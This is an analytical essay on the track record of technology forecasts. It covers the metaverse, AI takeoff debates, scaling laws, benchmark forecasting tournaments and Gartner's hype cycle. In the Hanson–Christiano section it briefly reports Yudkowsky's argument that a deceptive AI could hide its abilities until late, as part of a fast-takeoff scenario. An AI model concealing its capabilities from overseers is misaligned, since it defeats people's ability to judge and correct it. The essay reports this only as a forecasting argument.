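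Zuckerberg's defence is that people wanted the experience but not the headset. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Meta tries to resurrect the metaverse with its new VR Glasses* that he said Meta had held back until it could make the breakthroughs needed for mass adoption, and that the glasses, which weigh a fifth as much as a Quest 3, were one of them. Forecasts about computing have often come true late. Software, for example, moved to central servers about a decade later than Ellison predicted.

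Young people's habits also support the defenders. Roblox says about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use it every day (Mobilegamer.biz, *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls*, 2026). If they keep the habit as adults and later generations adopt it too, use will rise for decades. In VR, people are spending more on social games. Johnson (*Meta*, 2026) reports that in-app purchases on Quest headsets brought in more revenue than paid apps from January to September 2026, and connects this to free social games such as Gorilla Tag.

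The evidence about Quest spending is weak because it shows what existing VR users buy, not how many there are. The evidence about teenagers is better, but Roblox's daily users fell 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, partly because new safety tools reduced use. This was the first annual fall Roblox has reported. Daily users still rose by more than 30% in India and Japan, and from 123 million to 138 million worldwide between the second and third quarters.

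Zuckerberg forecast in 2021 that the metaverse would reach a billion people within ten years, so this defence works only until late 2031. Even under the loose definition, which counts Roblox, the platform would have to grow by about 49% a year to have a billion daily users by then.

Several developments before then would help settle the question. The case for "early" would be stronger if people outside gaming bought the VR Glasses, still used them a year later, and used them to meet other people as well as to watch films. It would also be stronger if today's teenage Roblox users stayed into their twenties, or if people could carry their virtual belongings between platforms. Roblox plans a small step in that direction by helping creators publish their games elsewhere from 2027. Poor sales of the glasses would weaken the case, though its defenders could blame the price. Meta charged $1,500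 for the Quest Pro headset in October 2022 and cut the price to $1,000 four months later. Poor sales of a light, cheap successor would be much stronger evidence against "early".

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Forecaster | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of active internet users will be in virtual worlds by the end of 2011 | Gartner, 2007 | Adoption and timing | Failed |
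| Most virtual worlds will not support profitable business before 2010 | Gartner, 2007 | Timing | Held |
| People will work, shop, study and play in one shared virtual world | Gartner, 2022 | Function | Failed: they use separate platforms, mostly for games |
| No single vendor will own it, and it will run on digital currencies and NFTs | Gartner, 2022 | Industry and mechanism | Failed: each company runs its own world, usually with its own currency |
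| 25% of people will spend an hour a day there by 2026 | Gartner, 2022 | Adoption and timing | Failed: none by the strict definition, under 3% by the loose one |
| Headset shipments will pass those of games consoles by about 2024 | World Economic Forum article, 2022 | Adoption | Failed |
| Meta will own the platform that follows the smartphone | Zuckerberg's aim from 2015 | Industry | Failed so far |
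| The metaverse will reach a billion people by 2031 | Zuckerberg, 2021 | Adoption and timing | Open, and far off |
| The market will be worth trillions by 2030 | Citigroup, McKinsey, Zuckerberg | Adoption | Open, but dependent on the definition |

The hardware improved largely as its makers had hoped. Quest 2, released in 2020 for $300, had a far more powerful chip and a sharper display than the first Quest of 2019. Within six months it had outsold all of Meta's earlier headsets combined. Quest 3 followed in 2023, and by 2024 Quest 3S offered the same chip for $300. But lower headset sales cut Reality Labs' revenue by 6% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that fall is normal, because Meta has released no new VR device since 2024.

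Better headsets did not produce mass adoption. Discomfort was one obstacle. In 2021 a journalist felt dizzy after about twenty minutes in a virtual world built by the Chinese company Baidu. In 2023 an employee of PICO, a rival headset maker, said he had left his own headset unused for six months and asked why anyone would wear such a heavy thing to watch videos. Meanwhile Roblox and Fortnite grew large on phones, computers and consoles that people already owned.

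## Forecasts about AI, 2008 to 2026

Unlike the metaverse forecasters, who expected too much, most people who made forecasts about AI in the 2020s underestimated its progress. The error is clearest in their numerical forecasts, such as those for test scores and company revenue. Structural forecasts about AI have a more mixed record, and several are still unresolved.

### One sudden project or broad growth

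In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded one of the first organisations to work on the risks of advanced AI, debated the future of machine intelligence on a blog. They agreed it would probably arrive within a century, but disagreed about how.

Yudkowsky expected an event he called FOOM, in which an AI that is good enough at designing AI improves itself, the improved version finds further improvements, and it soon far outstrips everything else. In Hanson's description, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find a big innovation in software architecture. Yudkowsky thought the leap would probably take weeks or less, but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible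 after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it.

Hanson reasoned from the history of growth, which he saw as steady apart from rare jumps to a much faster rate, such as those that came with farming and industry. He thought the economy might double every week to month after the next jump. He also forecast enormous change, but spread across the whole economy. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He expected emulations, software copies of human brains, to come first, in two to six decades.

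Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most deeply about whether a long trend is a good guide when its causes change. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Weak Inside View* that human engineers, all thinking at the same speed, had produced Moore's law. If minds a million times faster took over their work, he argued, progress ought to speed up, whatever the past trend. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky relied on his own ideas, which few other analysts had adopted or tested. Yudkowsky also argued that human thinking has obvious flaws, so an AI could surpass human ability just by correcting them. Hanson objected that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car.

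Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how developers would build AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's position looks less relevant than it did in 2008 because brain emulation has made far less progress than machine learning. Yudkowsky was right that people would build AI directly, but he expected intelligence to come mostly from deep insights into architecture. He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a person, whereas today's language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

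Hanson has been closer on who controls the technology. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on an index that combines many tests. Both companies are large and sell to the public, and no AI has raced ahead by redesigning itself. But Yudkowsky gave no date, so his forecast remains open.

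In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a checkable forecast from the gradual view. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that if AI transforms the economy, output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that developers will have AI that is mediocre at improving AI before they have AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that regulators could keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities, so growth might look ordinary until very late. That may be true, but it also means ordinary growth can't count against his view.

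Christiano was less certain than this suggests, since he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. He also gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did so in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by only about two to one. Revenue favours Christiano's view. AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year by the end of 2025, much as they would in an economy that was gradually reorganising around AI.

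### Drexler's many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a collection of services instead of a single self-improving agent. Developers can automate AI research one task at a time, including preparing data, designing networks and testing them, so progress could speed up without any system rewriting itself. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Drexler accepted that people might also build general agents with long-term goals, but thought nobody would need such agents to get superhuman help.

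Customers do buy AI as a service, and teams of AI programs divide up large jobs. But developers did not build a separate system for each task, because training one model on a broad range of text teaches it to translate, write code and answer legal questions. The limits on each job are also loosening, since agents now work for hours with access to their users' accounts.

Drexler's mechanism claim failed in its more informative version, that the systems themselves would be narrow. His defenders could reply that he allowed services to draw on broad knowledge, and that a large model which does one job and stops is a service in his sense. But almost any AI product would fit the forecast on that reading.

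### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word of unfamiliar text. Loss fell smoothly as they added text, computing power or parameters (the learned numbers in the network). For computing power C the relationship was roughly

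loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%, so a hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21%. Kaplan and colleagues expected this trend to continue well beyond their largest models.

In 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, forecast that language models would keep improving as they grew, provided somebody paid for the computing. OpenAI's GPT-3, released later that year, had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest models in the study and broadly followed its curve. The paper's advice on how to use computing power did not last. It recommended using ten times as much to make the network 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla,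 beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same computing power.

The curve also did not predict which abilities a model would have at a given loss. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, compared his forecasts with the results on two standard tests. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, he had predicted that progress would come mainly from larger models. When GPT-4 set a new record in 2023, he concluded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that scale had produced most of the gain.

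Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for another two and a half years would have expected about 88-fold growth, whereas the slower rate gives about tenfold. Errors in trend forecasts grow quickly with the length of the forecast, and one year of data was a poor basis for this one.

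### The plateau of late 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Other news outlets reported that new models from the leading companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Many commentators concluded that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

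A month later OpenAI announced o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers, rose from 2% to 24%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI system can fix real software bugs, rose from 55% to 72%. Both comparisons come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

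The broad claim of a plateau was wrong, but Sutskever had made the narrower claim that researchers needed to find the right thing to scale, and reinforcement learning turned out to be one such thing. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time per question, and software that lets them act as agents. In October 2026 he reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four had worked so far.

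Progress had sped up at about the time people declared it over. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests on one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It was 154 in late 2025, so a year of growth at that rate would have taken it to about 168. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

### Forecasts with numbers

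In 2021 Steinhardt ran one of the first careful tests of AI forecasts. He hired professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four AI benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters had to give a probability for every range of scores.

One of the tests was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to the level they had expected for 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that MMLU scores also ended far outside the range that forecasters had thought likely.

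Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain some of the error. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that a model would score above 50.3% by 2026. A model reached 50.3% in 2022.

Forecasters did better once they had seen how fast scores could rise. In July 2022 Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus both made predictions for June 2023, and the results fell well within their ranges. Hypermind's forecasters, however, missed on MMLU again.

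The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some participants were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting world events. They tried to persuade one another and then revised their forecasts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had answers, including questions on four AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, a reading test and the Olympiad gold medal. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results on these four a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

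Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the specialists' better forecasts about AI do not show that they were better judges in general. The specialists were also more optimistic about climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. For example, superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect more of their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

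The AI Digest, a newsletter and website, surveyed 421 of its readers around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close for most benchmarks, but they predicted only about half the actual combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many had assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

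| Quantity and date | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | 57.1% | 68% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, early 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score (computer-security tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, early 2025 | 62% | 82% |
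| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, early 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, early 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd's forecast comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025, and most of its members expected less than Todd did. Todd reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

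Todd concluded that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, estimating that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. That is generous, since taking three times as long as forecast would count as a clear miss in most fields. Todd also had a personal interest in the result, because he had been more bullish than most of the panel. However, the scores do not depend on his judgement, and two of his own forecasts were far too low.

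Todd traced these errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also underestimated how fast low scores can rise. If a model's score doubles in a year from 2% to 4%, the same pace would raise a 10% score to 20%, not 12%.

Even experts who raised their forecasts had trouble keeping up with AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

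The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

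Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, while the experts expected 2030 and the public 2033 (Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that models had probably already matched superforecasters on the test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

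### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasts were too high, including one that bears on safety. Steinhardt's 2021 contest included a test of robustness, which measured how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered to fool them. The 2022 result was somewhat below the 70.4% that forecasters expected, although progress on the other three tests was faster than expected. AI Digest readers also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

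*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and then improving extremely fast. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score reaching 85% by mid-2025, but it was 80.9% at the end of the year. Todd reports a later estimate of 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Although the scenario was unusually aggressive, its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

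Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, had tried the same approach in 2021 with "What 2026 Looks Like", writing down what he thought most plausible for the next year and then continuing the story year by year. He said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that the approach had worked better than he expected.

Forecasts about AI's effect on jobs have been far too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton now accepts that he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall. Software can now read some scans as well as specialists do, but radiologists also choose examinations,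 advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

The evidence on workplace adoption is more mixed. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most of the panel expected. But Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. Someone who had read only the benchmark results might have expected a much larger effect.

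In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn readers not to adopt this view just because the model GPT-5 had disappointed them. The economic figures so far are consistent with their forecast, but one year is too short to confirm it.

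Forecasters were not always too cautious about AI capabilities. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Its review of them, Open Philanthropy (2023), cites a 2021 analysis that found weak evidence of a bias towards overestimating the pace of progress. Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from the years since 2021, and much of it reflects the same few surprises about language models.

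### What a discount would have done

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson has asked people who expect advanced AI soon whether they would still expect it soon if they considered only how the field looks from the outside. From the outside, AI looks like another computing boom, and such booms have often disappointed, including the one in expert systems, which Senator compares with today's. A sceptic might therefore expect any AI forecast to come only partly true.

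The AI Digest survey can be used to test that rule. Halving every increase that the median reader predicted, starting from the scores after o3, would have made the forecast worse for four of the five benchmarks and for revenue. For Cybench the halved forecast is 48.5%, against a result of 82%, and for revenue it is about $10 billion, against $30.4 billion. Halving would have improved the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, where it gives 79.9%, against a result of 80.9%, and for public concern. It would also have worsened Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2022 and Todd's FrontierMath forecast.

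For structural claims the effect of scepticism depends on the claim.

| Claim | Forecaster | Kind | Result by December 2026 | Effect of scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small project will suddenly pull far ahead | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Mechanism and industry | Open, with no sign of it yet | Helped so far |
| Brain emulation will come before AI that people build directly | Hanson, 2008 | Mechanism | Very unlikely now | Helped |
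| Output will double in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano, 2018 | Trend | Open | Too early to say |
| Advanced AI will consist of many narrow systems | Drexler, 2019 | Mechanism | Failed | Helped |
| More computing power and data will keep improving models | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Trend | Held | Hurt |
| AI progress has stalled | Commentators, late 2024 | Trend | Failed | This was the sceptical view |
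| AI will take over AI research in 2027 | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Function and timing | Open; progress somewhat slower than forecast | Helped a little |
| Radiologists will be unnecessary by 2026 | Hinton, 2016 | Adoption and timing | Failed | Helped |

The asymmetry holds for the settled trend claims, those about scaling and the plateau, which resemble the numerical forecasts. Scepticism was useful for most of the other claims, but often for reasons that had little to do with hype. Drexler, for example, was wrong about the form AI would take, and he could have made the same mistake if AI had progressed more slowly.

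A skeptic can discount a revenue forecast by halving it, but rejecting a structural claim means putting another mechanism in its place. In 2008, Hanson accepted the view of most veteran AI researchers that success at building AI directly was many decades away. He therefore expected brain emulation to come first, which was further from what happened than Yudkowsky's expectation that people would build AI directly.

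Accuracy about numbers is also a poor guide to who is right about the larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that have since been answered was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. In the AI Digest survey, readers who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

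## Which kinds of claim held and what a consensus is worth

The table below splits the main forecasts into the six kinds of claim. *Held*, *late* and *failed* mean the same as in the earlier tables. *Other means* marks a claim that came true later than forecast and through a different technology. *Mixed* means one part did better than another. A dash means the forecaster made no claim of that kind, or one too vague to score.

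| Forecast | Function | Trend | Mechanism | Industry | Adoption | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer utility, 1961–66 | Other means | – | Failed | Late | Late | Failed |
| Chip trends (Moore), 1965–75 | Held | Held | – | – | – | Held |
| Communication by computer (Licklider and Taylor), 1968 | Late | – | Held | – | – | Failed |
| Paperless office, 1975 | Held | – | Held | Failed | Late | Mixed |
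| Expert systems and the Fifth Generation, 1977–83 | Other means | – | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Ubiquitous computing (Weiser), 1991 | Held | – | Failed | – | Failed | Mixed |
| Interfaces without commands (Nielsen), 1993 | Other means | – | Failed | – | – | Failed |
| "Daily Me" (Negroponte), 1995 | Held | – | Held | Failed | Held | – |
| Pocket computer and video on demand (Gates), 1995 | Held | – | Held | Failed | Held | – |
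| Network computer (Ellison), 1995 | Other means | – | Failed | Mixed | Failed | Failed |
| Clock speeds (chip industry roadmap), 2001 | – | Failed | – | – | – | – |
| Semantic web, 2001 | Other means | – | Failed | Failed | Held | – |
| Metaverse, 2007–22 | Failed | – | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| AI as many narrow services (Drexler), 2019 | – | – | Failed | – | – | – |
| Scaling of language models (Kaplan and colleagues), 2020 | – | Held | – | – | – | – |

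The table excludes forecasts that are still open, such as Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff. Ellison's claim about function was that people would always have the latest software, which they got through browsers on ordinary PCs.

### The pattern and its exceptions

Eleven of the 12 function claims have come true, so forecasters were good at guessing what people would use computers for. But only five held outright, and three of those had no date to check, since Negroponte and Gates gave no usable dates and Moore's dates applied only to his trend claim. One came true late, and five came true late and by other means. Only four of the 12 mechanism claims held, and none of the eight industry claims held in full. Of the nine forecasts with a usable date, only Moore's got the date entirely right.

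A function claim can come true in many ways, but a mechanism claim comes true only if one particular technology beats all its rivals, including some that nobody has invented yet. *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) gives the example of small flying vehicles for city travel. These would need a great deal of automation, and participants in one workshop pointed out that the same automation in ordinary cars would probably solve many congestion problems by itself. Progress that helps a favoured technology often helps its rivals too. For instance, the network computer depended on cheap chips, which also made PCs cheaper.

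Three of the four mechanism claims that held described smaller, cheaper or better-connected versions of computers that already existed. In the fourth, Negroponte predicted only that software would choose the news.

Industry claims are also risky because innovating firms often fail. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, finds this hardly surprising given how uncertain innovation is. Anyone who predicts which firm will supply a new technology is choosing from a group where most will fail, and the eventual winner may not have entered the market yet.

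The metaverse is the main exception to the pattern. Its function and adoption claims both failed, although the headsets improved. The semantic web's adoption claim held but its mechanism claim failed, because search companies rewarded websites for adding simple labels. Trend claims have the strongest support, but the table has only three of them, and most of the support comes from Farmer and Lafond's thousands of test forecasts. The clock-speed forecast shows that even a long trend can stop within a few years.

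### How much 12 cases can show

The cases in the table are there because people remember them, and people remember forecasts that succeeded or failed spectacularly. A forecast that came half true in an unremarkable way is less likely to have a history written about it. This may exaggerate the gap between how well claims about function and claims about mechanism held up. The semantic web, for example, is well known partly because the errands it promised became possible without the labels it proposed.

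A fairer sample would be predictions listed in advance. *MIT Technology Review* has named ten "breakthrough technologies" a year since 2001. In January 2026 it published an editorial about why some had failed, based on an MIT course taught by Fábio Duarte and James Scott, according to MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops*. An earlier essay, *techno-optimism and the flop* (Duarte and Zhang, 2025), explains the failures in much the same terms as the table. Each pick is a prediction that a particular technology (the form) will serve a function people value, but a different form may end up serving it.

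Their main example is Project Loon, a 2015 pick. Google planned to use high-altitude balloons to bring the internet to the 60% of the world's people who lacked it. It shut the project down in 2021, and other companies, notably the satellite service Starlink, have pursued the goal since. Another 2015 pick, communication between cars, was supposed to make driving safer, but self-driving cars have progressed without it. The editors knew that their dates were uncertain. They picked cancer genomics in 2011, when reading the genes of a patient's healthy and cancerous tissue cost $30,000, and it became practical only as the price of a genome fell towards $1,000. "We prefer to be early than late," MIT Technology Review's *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* explained. Duarte and Zhang did not count how many of the first 240 picks succeeded, so the lists do not yet provide a base rate.

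Counting late fulfilment also makes function claims look better. Five of the 12 function claims held outright, as did four of the 12 mechanism claims, which is almost no difference. The gap appears only when every claim has until December 2026 to come true. It is therefore a reliable guide to whether a function will ever arrive, but not to whether it will arrive by a certain year.

Twelve cases also leave a wide range of possible success rates. Suppose every mechanism claim had the same chance p of holding, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k successes in 12 is then

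C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from 12. If p were 65%, four or fewer successes would occur only about once in 40 tries. If p were 10%, four or more would be equally rare. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from about 10% to about 65%. For function claims, the same calculation gives 62% to almost 100% if late successes count, and 15% to 72% if they do not. So the record shows that claims about mechanism often fail, but it can't say whether they fail a third of the time or nine times in ten.

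Even these intervals are too narrow, because the cases are not independent. The predictions about expert systems, the semantic web and Nielsen's interfaces all assumed that people would first have to organise knowledge for the computer, so one mistake appears three times in the mechanism column. The predictions about the computer utility and the network computer both wrongly assumed that people would be content with a terminal.

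The success of function claims may also be specific to computing. In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, the marketing professor Steven Schnaars argued that most forecasts of fast-growing markets were far too optimistic, and that computing was the only industry where such forecasts had consistently come true. He attributed this to the consistent direction of change, rather than its speed. Computers got cheaper and better year after year, so products that were too expensive when they were predicted eventually became affordable. In other industries, changes tended to push firms one way and then another. The LessWrong post *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces the passage.

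### How forecasters come to agree on a mistake

Forecasters can also share a mistake, and their agreement then makes it look like knowledge. In *Forecasting* (1978), Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and found that their accuracy depended mainly on a few core assumptions and much less on how sophisticated the method was. He also found that forecasters kept using outdated assumptions, which he called "assumption drag". A revised forecast can therefore still contain part of the old mistake. IDC, for example, repeatedly lowered its forecast for Itanium, an Intel server processor, over four years.

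When many forecasters take the same assumption from the same source, they will all be wrong if it is wrong. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, warned that similar results from different forecasts do not make them more reliable, because environmental forecasters commonly share outlooks, methods and data. He argued that disagreement among forecasts reveals uncertainty, but that a lack of disagreement does not prove the forecasts are certain.

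Enthusiasm can spread in the same way. Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed 20 years of forecasts about growing markets and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. They thought many of the forecasters had fallen in love with the technology or been "unduly swayed by the 'spirit of the times'". Schnaars's book gave a success rate of about 20%, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reported. He advised asking who the customers were, whether the product gave them something they lacked, and whether the benefit was worth the price.

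One of his examples was the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen that the American phone company AT&T launched in 1964. Forecasters expected 100,000 to be in use by 1975. In a 1969 study for AT&T, the Institute for the Future predicted three million in the United States by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. Schnaars wrote that study after study predicted the same thing. Customers were impressed by the Picturephone, but very few would pay for it. AT&T had paid for at least one of the studies that supported its plans, and a reader who treated each study as separate evidence would have counted the same enthusiasm several times.

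Forecasters thought the Picturephone would replace business trips and visits to shops. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) studied old forecasts like this, about how information technology would affect traffic and transport, and identified seven recurring features that point to pitfalls. One of their conclusions, as van der Duin and colleagues summarise it, was that forecasters often overlook or misjudge the social changes a new technology needs. A video call can convey the words of a sales meeting, but the customer may still expect the salesman to come in person.

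Geels and Smit also argued that expectations help to bring about the developments they describe. This idea is the basis of a field called the sociology of expectations. A bold promise wins money and staff for a project, so rival companies or governments start their own. Commentators then cite the spending as evidence that the technology is coming, although nobody has learned anything new about whether it works. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project led to programmes in the United States, Britain and Europe. The trillion-dollar estimates for the metaverse followed Facebook's change of name.

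Money can still be an accurate signal, since it also pays for progress. Chipmakers kept to their roadmap partly because every supplier expected the others to. Spending helps most when more engineers can solve the remaining problems. It did little for expert systems, whose approach was wrong for the larger goal, and Meta's spending improved its headsets without making many more people want them.

Geels and Smit thought that sweeping promises give way to modest ones as an inherent part of technological development. Promoters need sweeping promises at the start, when they have little else to show. So agreement is probably least informative early on, when the promises are largest. By the same reasoning, a shrinking promise is weak evidence that a technology will fail.

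### What studies of the hype cycle found

Gartner turned this rise and fall into a single curve, the hype cycle, and publishes annual charts that place new technologies along it. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover as people find practical uses. Gartner judges a technology's position partly from stock-market activity, media coverage and its clients' enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. These all measure people's interest. Large companies use the charts to decide on strategy and investment, so a chart could affect the next year's evidence.

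Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas for power stations), they compared Gartner's placing with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and suggested that it needed a mathematical model to measure a technology's position instead of relying on judgement.

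The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's general charts. When his firm, Icon Ventures, described how well the predictions had held up, its answer was "Not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a networking blog, lists his lessons, including that many technologies simply die and that others advance while nobody is paying attention. He also found that the charts missed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. The same thing happened with generative AI. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Gartner was featuring NFTs, digital humans and the metaverse, and generative AI returned to the chart only in 2023, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

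The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. Some, such as cloud computing, spread without a bust. Of those that fall into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten do not recover. This supports the writer David Gerard's complaint that people with a failed technology use the hype cycle to argue that success is inevitable. Gartner's Mark Raskino has said that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, so it could take decades to prove such people wrong.

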